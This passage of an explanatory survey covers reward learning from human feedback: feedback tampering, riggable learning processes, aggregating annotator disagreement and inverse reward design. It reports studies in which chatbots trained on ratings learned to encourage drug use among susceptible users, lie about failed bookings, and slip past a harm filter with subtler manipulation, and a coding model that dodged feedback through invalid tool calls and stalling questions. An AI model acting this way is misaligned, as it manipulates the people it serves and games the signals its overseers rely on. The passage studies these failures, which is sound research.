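If developers collect all the judgements before training, the system can exploit errors in the reward model but can't affect the judgements. As the failure in Pong showed, developers have good reason to keep collecting judgements during training. But the system's behaviour can then affect the feedback that determines its later reward. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, point out that if one answer leads to a reward that is easier to earn than another, training favours behaviour that makes people more likely to give that answer. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this kind of influence on how people train or update a reward function as feedback tampering.

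A system can learn to influence people's answers without intending to, because behaviour that happens to produce favourable answers earns more reward and training reinforces it. *REALab* (2020) argues that any way of collecting feedback is open to such influence, and that people may come to approve of actions they would not have endorsed at first.

### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a child choosing between becoming a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Rewards are easier to earn in banking, so a banker gets 10 and a doctor gets 1.

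A learning process is riggable if the learner's actions can shift its expected result, and unriggable otherwise. It is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the world that the learner's actions do not change. Which of these terms applies to the child's learning depends on what the parents would say.

| What the child expects | What the choice of parent does | The process is |
|---|---|---|
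| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | Nothing, since both would give the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin toss | Leaves the odds at 50:50, but decides the career if the parents disagree | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Decides the career | Riggable |

To state this exactly, let $h$ be a complete history of what the learner did and observed, and let $P(R \mid h)$ be the probability that the process gives to the reward function $R$ after that history. If the learner follows policy $\pi$, the expected reward function is

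$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R.$$

The process is unriggable if, at every point in the run, this sum is the same whichever policy the learner follows from then on. With the coin tosses, the sum is half the banker's reward function plus half the doctor's, whichever parent the child asks. In the last row of the table, the sum is the banker's reward function if the child asks the mother and the doctor's if the child asks the father.

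The process is uninfluenceable if we can write

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $\mu$ stands for a way the world might be. Here the world settles the reward, and the history is only evidence about which world the learner is in.

The coin-toss case fails this test. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child in that world becomes certain that banking is right after asking the mother, or that medicine is right after asking the father. The world remains possible after either answer, so both certainties would have to be correct in it, but no fact about the world can make them both correct.

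### What a learner does with this freedom

In a small grid version of the story, money is one square north of the agent's starting point, a stethoscope is one square south, the father is one square west and the mother is two squares east. Each step reduces the total reward by 0.1. Reaching the money gives 10 under the banker's reward function, reaching the stethoscope gives 1 under the doctor's, and reaching either ends the run. The first parent the agent visits determines its reward function. If it visits neither, each reward function has a weight of one half.

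The researchers compared this agent with one whose reward is whatever the mother would say, whether or not anyone asks her. They also used the mother's answer to calculate the true value of what each agent did.

| What the parents would say | What the first agent learns to do | Nominal value | True value | Value for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
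| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer a coin toss | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent's question is pointless. The mother always says "banker", but the reward becomes the banker's only after the agent visits her, so the agent spends five steps on a trip that should take one. Going straight to the money would be better under both reward functions.

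When both parents would say "doctor", the agent earns the most reward by never asking. It then gets half of the banker's 10, minus 0.1 for one step, which is 4.9. Asking the nearer parent and fetching the stethoscope would earn 0.7. By the parents' actual standard, however, the agent that never asks achieves nothing and wastes a step.

In the coin-toss case, the agent asks the father because he is closer. It earns 9.7 or 0.7 with equal probability, which averages 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and then the agent pursues the wrong career by the mother's standard and gets −0.3. The true value is therefore $0.5 \times 5.2 + 0.5 \times (-0.3) = 2.45$.

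A riggable process can even lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose that asking the mother in the original story reduces the reward by 1 under either career. Asking the father is then better for a banker (10 against 9) and for a doctor (1 against 0). But the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", so asking her yields 9 and asking him yields 1. The child therefore asks the mother, giving up 1 to get the answer that is easier to satisfy.

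Armstrong and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In their example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The process is unriggable because there is a 50% chance that the reward will be for a white victory, whether or not the agent swaps them. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps the rewards and then loses.

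They also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, if we allow enough possible worlds. But in the version they construct for the coin-toss parents, if both would say "banker", the reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, which neither parent asked for. Because the two processes have the same expected results, they also lead to the same behaviour, including any manipulation.

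### The envelope

Suppose a system is instructed to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago. This instruction is uninfluenceable, because the system cannot change what that person wrote. If the instruction is instead to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it is highly riggable, because the system can write the message itself. Armstrong and colleagues propose a third instruction, which is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had turned the system on. The system can still tamper with the envelope, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the message would otherwise have been.

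The same idea can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Developers choose a default policy $\pi_0$, and the reward in each possible world is the one the process would have arrived at under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

In the grid, the mother's answer counted as correct because the default policy was to walk to her. If the researchers had made walking to the father the default, the agent that asked him in the coin-toss case would have had a true value of 5.2 instead of 2.45. The remedy stops the learner from choosing whichever parent is convenient, but only because the developers have already chosen which parent counts.

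A system told to follow what a parent would have said also needs definitions of "parent" and "asking" settled in advance, and it has to estimate a message that nobody will write. Most awkwardly, Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Someone might tell an assistant to accept every invitation and regret it a month later. They would not have had that regret if the assistant had stayed off, so an assistant following the counterfactual envelope would go on accepting invitations.

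*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes another remedy, which keeps live feedback but collects it separately from the action the agent takes. An action that corrupts the feedback then gets no extra credit for doing so. The proof assumes that tampering affects all queries equally. That might hold for an assistant that raises every rating by putting its user in a good mood, but it wouldn't for one that convinces the user that a particular brand of vitamins is good.

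### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a chatbot learns when users' ratings are its reward. The chatbot started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. It talked to users simulated by a language model, which also rated its replies. A training method called KTO then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated.

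| Setting | How the simulated users rated | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Users with a harmful desire, such as returning to drugs, liked support for it | To encourage them, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip | Users disliked hearing of errors and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | Users who went ahead enjoyed it and could rate later messages higher | To leave out the drawbacks and push them towards it |
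| Political questions | Users liked agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot exploited users' existing rating habits. In the advice setting, it changed what users did, which changed how they later rated it. This is closer to the child's choice of parent.

Real users would probably not all thank a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tried mixed populations. Even when only 2% of the therapy users rated such encouragement highly, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and to encourage only them. If sound advice pleases only the other 98% and encouragement pleases only the 2%, giving everyone sound advice satisfies 98% of users, encouraging everyone satisfies 2%, and treating the groups differently satisfies them all. A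 developer tracking average satisfaction would see only a small improvement, from 98% to 100%, when the chatbot began targeting the 2%.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in standard safety data, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting, and in the booking setting it backfired. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead asked questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?", which were much harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

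Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they didn't change at all. Adding safety data improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot much less harmful.

The researchers wrote the rules for the ratings, so the study shows what training can do if some users rate in these ways, but not how many real users do. They also call the advice setting unrealistic. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the result does not seem specific to one model. Paid annotators should be harder to target individually, because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge it, but it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

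### Evidence from real users

Later work with real users shows milder versions of these effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for Meta's chatbot partly on hearts, which users can attach to messages they love. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to different versions of the chatbot. Giving hearts a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling that weight raised it by 28% compared with the original version.

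The replies became more positive in tone. When the team optimised too strongly for hearts, the model repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often give hearts when they say goodbye, so a farewell can attract one even if the conversation was no better. The paper's results show that helpfulness and safety scores both fell, although its introduction says the gain came while maintaining them. The study is good evidence that a model can learn to elicit more approval from real people, but not that the model changed what they wanted.

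A model can also learn to avoid feedback, like the agent in the grid that never visited a parent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer, a coding model made by the company Cursor, on how users respond to its work. They can release an updated version as often as every five hours. At first they excluded cases from training if the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, so those failures never counted against it. Later it put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written.

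The team fixed the first problem by counting broken calls as failures. They found the second through monitoring and changed the reward function. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than a benchmark, so each attempt to cheat effectively becomes a bug report. This is plausible for code, since people tend to notice when a program doesn't work, but less so when the system's influence leaves people satisfied.

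In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

In separate data from users who had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three distortions received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users' value judgements or actions had actually become distorted, apparently because these users often expressed regret. A user who regrets sending a message that Claude wrote may well click thumbs-down, but one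 whom Claude has convinced of a conspiracy theory probably won't.

The study can't show that the distortion caused users to like these conversations, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated different replies. It also doesn't show that training on ratings caused the distortion. The researchers also tested a standard reward model (also called a preference model) on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies like those in the conversations. Choosing the replies it scored highest didn't change the problem much in either direction, even though users seemed to like such replies.

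### Preferences that change for good

In the cases so far, we could at least say what the person had wanted before the system interfered. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a system should do when the change in what a person wants lasts and the person is content with it. In one of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Either request could be the one the assistant should follow.

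Their model gives a person a different reward function for each state of mind and lets the system's actions affect which state the person is in. For example, Bob would hate to be shown conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. Showing them to him is worth −100 under his original reward function and 100 under his new one. If the system scores each round by the reward function Bob has at the time, the total is −100 after the first round, zero after the second, and positive from the third on. Over three or more rounds, the system therefore scores higher by converting him than by leaving him as he was.

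Judging everything by Bob's original standards would protect him, but if he had been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his reward function, the system would keep him one even if he later began to doubt. Using people's original standards can also make them miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial reward function will push him into poetry and keep him there.

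Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Often rewards changing the person, as with Bob |
| The person's at the end | Ignores what they thought before, so converting Bob pays even in a single round |
| The person's at the start | Locks in early views, and can still change the person, as with Derek |
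| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people to develop further, and can still favour unwanted influence |
| The person's at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how their preferences develop | In most of the examples, permits only doing nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring all later rewards | Makes the system less capable, and can still favour clickbait, which pays off at once |
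| One chosen version of the person's | Somebody has to choose the version |
| Every version's, with none worse off than if the system did nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

They place standard training on human comparisons close to the second row, because annotators judge an answer after it has influenced them.

The paper assumes that the system already knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how its actions would change them, so more data wouldn't resolve the difficulty. The mathematics can't resolve it either, because the same numbers can fit quite different situations. If the conspiracy theories were replaced with piano lessons, which a child hates at first and is later glad to have had, many people would side with the later self. As with Nora's doughnuts, somebody has to supply a normative assumption.

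Carroll and colleagues are nevertheless cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which of a person's selves should count. This reasoning seems fair for friends and teachers, but a friend's income doesn't usually depend on how satisfied we are with the result, and a friend influences a few people, while a chatbot may influence millions.

### Persuasion, teaching and manipulation

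A rule against all influence would exclude tutors and therapists, whose purpose is to change people. Sharma and colleagues offer criteria that can help separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. They ask whether an interaction leaves people holding accurate beliefs, making value judgements that are really their own, and acting in line with their values.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. If an assistant changes their answer by showing them good evidence that endangered species live there, it is teaching them, because their beliefs become more accurate. If it argues openly that the local economy matters more, it is trying to persuade them, and they can weigh the argument against what they care about. If it falsely tells them the forest is scrubland, or wears down their concern for wildlife without their noticing, it is manipulating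 them.

A true statement can also be manipulative. The booking chatbot's warning about bad weather in New York may be accurate, but the chatbot gave it because such warnings had prevented poor ratings after failed bookings. A developer could test for this by changing only whether the booking succeeds and checking whether the warning disappears. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison when they gave their trained chatbot two nearly identical users, one described as gullible and the other as independent. It encouraged only the gullible user to take drugs. Good teachers also adapt to their students, but they don't give harmful advice to the more trusting ones.

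This test can't detect influence that works equally well on everyone. It is also hard to judge whether someone's value judgements are really their own, because doing so presupposes an answer to the question about Alice. Sharma and colleagues appeal to the deeper principles that guide a person across many situations, but those can change as well. Accuracy of belief is easier to use, since others can check it without relying on the person's approval. If the conspiracy theories are false, it gives a reason to side with the original Bob, however happy he is with them later. It doesn't help with Derek, who could know exactly what a poet's life is like, want it beforehand and still hate it afterwards.

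## Many annotators and one reward function

Even if all the premises so far hold, annotators may disagree, and developers usually train one reward model on all their judgments. Premise 8 is that many people's judgments combine into one reward function. In one sense they always do, because the trained model gives each response a single score. But that score may match no annotator's preferences, so it is less clear what it represents.

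### What the fit does with disagreement

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company's chatbot advises students on college admissions, and the company asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Income is the hidden context here, since the reward model has no information about it.

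Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes, and that reading about the grant has a value of −1 for each of them and 20 for each of the others. The average value of mentioning the grant is then $0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 20 = 3.2$. But 80% vote against mentioning it, so its fitted reward is $\ln(0.2/0.8)$, or about −1.39, relative to leaving it out.

With more than two options, the outcome also depends on how each option does against the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, an option's average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give any option any score.

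Suppose three people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, two people rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses without error. With C's reward set to zero, the fit gives the following result.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

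Three of the five people prefer A to B, yet B gets the higher reward. With only one number per answer, the fit can't reproduce the votes on all three pairs. It matches each answer's average win rate instead, so it predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

The winner also depends on which comparisons the developers collect, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. If nobody had written C, A would have beaten B by three votes to two. A would also get a higher reward than B if the comparison of A with B appeared more than twice as often as each of the other two comparisons.

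Real reward models follow the Borda count only roughly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that they learn from a sparse sample of comparisons and must generalise across prompts, which obscures the rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that the fit respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. But the majority for each comparison is then just that evaluator's choice. If one of the five people, chosen at random, compares A with B, the data has a 40% chance of recording a win for B.

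### Whether B's higher reward is a mistake

By the standard of majority rule, it is a mistake, because A beats every other answer by three votes to two. Developers who accept this standard can change the formula they use for fitting. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents formulas that approximate other voting rules. Copeland's rule counts how many rivals an option beats by a majority, and Kemeny's rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. Both would put A first here.

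B looks better if the aim is an answer that everyone can accept, because everyone ranks it first or second, while two people rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes the Borda count as favouring compromises over polarising answers with narrow majorities. Favouring compromises is reasonable when choosing a default answer that everyone will receive, although a ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone objects to their last choice.

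The votes don't determine which option has the highest average value. Suppose the three people value A at 10, B at 9 and C at 0, while the other two value B at 10, C at 5 and A at 0. B is then worth 9.4 on average and A only 6. But if the three instead value B at 1, and the two value C at 9 and A at 8, with the other values unchanged, A averages 9.2 and B 4.6. The rankings, and therefore the votes, are the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of this kind aren't always enough to identify the option with the highest average value.

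*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures such losses by dividing the best achievable average value by the trained system's average value. If A is worth 9.2 and training selects B, worth 4.6, the distortion is 2. The paper obtains less pessimistic limits on distortion by assuming that people choose probabilistically, so that their errors reveal something about how much they care.

The fit ranks options by average value if the hidden differences between people are independent across options and follow the same reasonably well-behaved distribution. The grant example violates this condition because one option matters enormously to a few people.

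Whether B's reward is correct therefore depends on a standard that can't be derived from the votes. Developers who use the usual fit adopt something close to the Borda count, probably in most cases without deciding to. Premise 8 holds only in the weak sense that the answers yield some reward function, and other defensible rules would yield different ones.

### Error, values and different questions

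Annotators can split 60 to 40 for several reasons, which call for different responses. If they are choosing between two answers that name different capitals of Australia, some of them are wrong. Developers can collect more votes, recruit better-informed people or let annotators look up the answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* accepts reducing the votes to a single verdict in such cases, because if independent judges are each right more often than wrong, the majority is likely to be right.

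If the answers differ in how freely they joke about religion, annotators may disagree about which is better, perhaps without anyone being wrong, and more careful annotators would still disagree. The paper argues that when developers want to know a community's standards, this disagreement is what they are measuring, so they should pass on the percentage of annotators who preferred each answer and not just which answer won. They also shouldn't treat high agreement between annotators as a sign of good data.

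If the annotators are instead supposed to decide the matter, combining their votes is a question of fairness. Majority rule is the default, and it is easier to accept when people vote on many issues and each is sometimes in the majority. Low-income students would have little reason to accept it if richer users outvoted them on every question about money. In their case, though, developers may not need a compromise, because they could have the chatbot ask about income, which would turn the hidden context into an input.

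Annotators can also disagree because they are answering different questions, as with the readings of "helpful" discussed earlier. In that case, developers should separate the questions instead of averaging the answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues show what can happen when the questions are not separated, using an Anthropic dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

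| Training data | Jailbreaks on which the harmful answer scored higher | Agreement with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both combined, with cautious scoring | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows results for the researchers' own method, which estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The range tends to be wide where the two kinds of judgement conflict, and cautious scoring uses the low end of the range. This caution produced the improvement, since the same model without it scored the harmful answer higher on 32.1% of jailbreaks. Cautious scoring makes sense for dangerous requests, but it would probably favour bland answers in matters of taste.

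Developers can't distinguish these causes from the votes alone. They could give annotators a reliable source and ask again, which should reduce factual errors. They could also ask each annotator what they took the question to mean. Disagreement that remains after both steps is more likely to be about values.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

In a July 2026 preprint, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues give more weight to annotators who seem reliable. They assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which may be a tie. They say they don't mean to force a single objectively correct answer on people, but they still infer one verdict for each pair.

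The method alternates between two steps until its estimates settle. It first uses its current estimate of each annotator's accuracy to calculate how probable each verdict (one answer, the other or a tie) is for each pair. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each annotator gives each verdict, depending on which verdict is correct. An annotator's reliability is the rate at which they choose correctly, averaged across the three possible correct verdicts.

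The researchers then drop the pairs that the method classifies as ties and give more weight in training to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators and the method's scaling coefficient set to 1, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a three-to-two vote has 0.51.

Tests of the method used two datasets, three training methods and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Automatic benchmarks compared the trained models' answers with those of older GPT-4 models. Of 36 scores, 32 rose, 15 of them significantly. In a typical case, a Llama model's win rate on one benchmark rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The largest gain on that benchmark was from 6.1% to 26.1%, but the same model had scored 36.9% before any of this training, so the method only partly reversed the drop.

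These results suggest that the method removes some noise, at least for small models, but they don't show that everything it removed was error. In one dataset, the method classified 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under simple averaging. If people disagreed about those pairs because of their values, the method discarded disagreement that developers should have kept. The other dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each answer's position in the list as a stand-in for the annotator's identity.

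The method also can't detect a bias that most annotators share. Suppose four of five annotators always prefer the answer that agrees with a user's factual mistake, such as one about Sydney, and the fifth always prefers the correction. If the method starts from the majority's verdicts, it will treat the agreeable answers as the true preferences. Leaving ties aside, it will rate the four as perfectly reliable and the fifth as always wrong. This strengthens the error, because the fifth vote gets no weight and a four-to-one vote is weighted like a unanimous one, at 0.88 instead of the 0.64 it would get if everyone counted equally.

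The opposite explanation, in which the fifth annotator is always right and the other four are always wrong, fits the votes equally well. Nora's case had the same kind of ambiguity, since reversing both signs left her behaviour unchanged. Choosing between the two explanations requires something other than the votes, such as an assumption that most people are usually right. Developers could do better by including some comparisons whose correct answers they have checked independently.

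### Exaggerating to get a better result

Annotators who know how developers combine answers can sometimes gain by answering dishonestly. In the five-person example, B gets the higher reward even though three people like A best. If two of those three falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5 while A's stays at 0.6, so A gets the higher reward.

The same thing can happen when a learner estimates each person's reward function and averages the results. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that we can put in terms of two chatbot answers. One annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. The balanced answer has 0.5 of each, while the technical answer has 0.75 of detail and no warmth.

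| First annotator's report | Reported average, balanced answer | Reported average, technical answer | What the first annotator gets | True average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one dishonest annotator can reduce the average benefit almost to zero. In their example, the annotator claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about, because it accompanies the result the annotator wants.

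A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences. The paper shows that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with $k$ annotators achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, or 10% with ten annotators. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must always follow one particular voter, always choose between the same two options, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. A rule that follows one voter does badly when everyone else wants something different.

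Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each feature and takes the median. If five people value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the last person claims 100, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3. Annotators still have a small incentive to misreport because the learner estimates their values from a limited number of noisy comparisons. This incentive shrinks as each person answers more questions.

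The paper also argues that the median approaches the average as the number of annotators grows. That is true if people's values are spread evenly around the average, but not in the grant example, where the median value of mentioning the grant is −1 and the average is 3.2.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine people's reported preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. They show that a method is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect gets their favourite from a menu that only other people's reports can change. One such method picks an annotator at random and follows that person's preferences. With the two annotators above, this gives an average benefit of 0.4375, compared with 0.5 if both are honest and the learner averages their values. Another method takes a separate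 vote on each choice between two options and counts only which option each person prefers, so claiming to care more has no effect.

These results show what an annotator could gain from strategic feedback, but not how many annotators try it. A contractor paid per comparison has little reason to care about the outcome. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but probably few understand it. Organised users with a political cause are a more plausible concern. People may also deliberately corrupt feedback data to damage a system, and other researchers study how to make training robust to this.

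Payments are another way to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that can get people to answer subjective questions truthfully, even when nobody can check the answers at the time. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

Preventing exaggeration can also stop people from reporting strong preferences that they really have. If the company with the admissions chatbot counted only which option each student preferred, no student could gain by overstating how much the grant mattered. But the low-income students would lose 80 votes to 20, with no way to show that they had far more at stake.

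## Methods that do not take statements at face value

Some methods correct one assumption at a time, for example by accounting for what evaluators believed, asking them again once they know the outcome, or using the answer they would have given without the system. In other methods, a learner treats a statement as evidence about limited circumstances, elicits it through conversation, or combines it with many others into a reward function that nobody stated. Developers can also write down principles and have a model apply them.

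### A reward function as evidence

Alice, an engineer, is programming a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises grass. Then the robot comes to some lava. Her function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive into the lava.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, use this example to argue that even a reward function written by its designer is only evidence of what she wants. Their learner assumes that designers tend to choose functions that lead to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. Let $w$ be a guess at the true value of each kind of ground, and let $\tilde\phi$ be how much of each kind the robot would cross in Alice's environment if it followed her function. Then

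$$P(\text{Alice's function} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi},$$

where $\beta$ again sets how reliable the person is. Alice's environment contains no lava, so the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero and the value of lava drops out. She would have been equally likely to write this function whether a square of lava was worth 10, 0 or −10. After reading it, the learner is exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before.

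A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes eight steps. If the three possible rewards for lava are equally likely, they average 0, so a robot that maximises its average reward takes the direct route, which scores −4 against −8 for the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot judge each route by the worst reward it considers possible. The direct route then scores −14 (−4 for the steps and −10 for the lava), so the robot takes the detour, which still scores −8.

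In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the function literally, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no category for lava. Both robots did worse when they relied on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target. The designers were simulated too, so the experiments don't show how well the formula describes the functions that real engineers write.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same caution would make the robot avoid a giant pot of gold if Alice had never mentioned gold. They expect that the robot will have to ask her questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) collects more evidence at the start by having designers write a separate reward function for each of several environments and treating each function as an observation. The paper reports that this was less work for the designers and led to better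 results.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary instructions. Someone who tells an assistant to accept every invitation probably has their usual two or three a week in mind. The instruction is good evidence of what they want in such a week, but weak evidence of what they want in a week with twenty invitations. However, the assistant can only reason this way if it knows which situations the person was thinking of. Alice's robot has an exact model of her environment, but people rarely list the cases they have considered.

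The formula also assumes that a designer's errors are unsystematic, so it can't correct for an engineer who habitually underrates the damage to grass. And it assumes that there is a true reward to recover. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, states that the designer knows this reward implicitly, which is a version of premise 1.

### A person who knows the reward and a robot that doesn't

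*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models learning from a person as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot tries to serve the person's preferences without acquiring them. For example, if it sees someone head for the coffee machine every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

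The person has a reason to teach the robot, because the robot will act on what it learns. In the paper's example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while the robot watches. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. In one case, a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49, and the robot assumes that the person simply makes whatever they like best.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot then makes | Worth | Total |
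|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, and gains 4.10. The robot wrongly concludes that they value the two equally, but this leads it to do what they want. A good teacher therefore won't always demonstrate their favourite choice. A robot could try to allow for this, but it has to know whether the person is teaching.

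Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the robot gets this wrong. Suppose it knows that walking on pavement is allowed and thinks there is a 50% chance that walking on grass is too. It then sees a person take the pavement. Someone who is just going somewhere would choose the pavement half the time if grass was allowed and always if it wasn't, so the probability that grass is allowed falls to

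$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 1} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

A person teaching a robot that grass is allowed would walk on it. If the person stays off the grass, a robot that assumes they are teaching becomes certain that grass is forbidden, even though they may not have been trying to teach anything.

Milli and Dragan prove that mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching is at least as harmful as mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour. Their proof starts with a person who isn't teaching and a robot that correctly assumes this. If the person starts teaching in a way that helps this robot, the result improves or stays the same. If the robot instead starts assuming that the person is teaching, the result gets worse or stays the same, because its original assumption was right.

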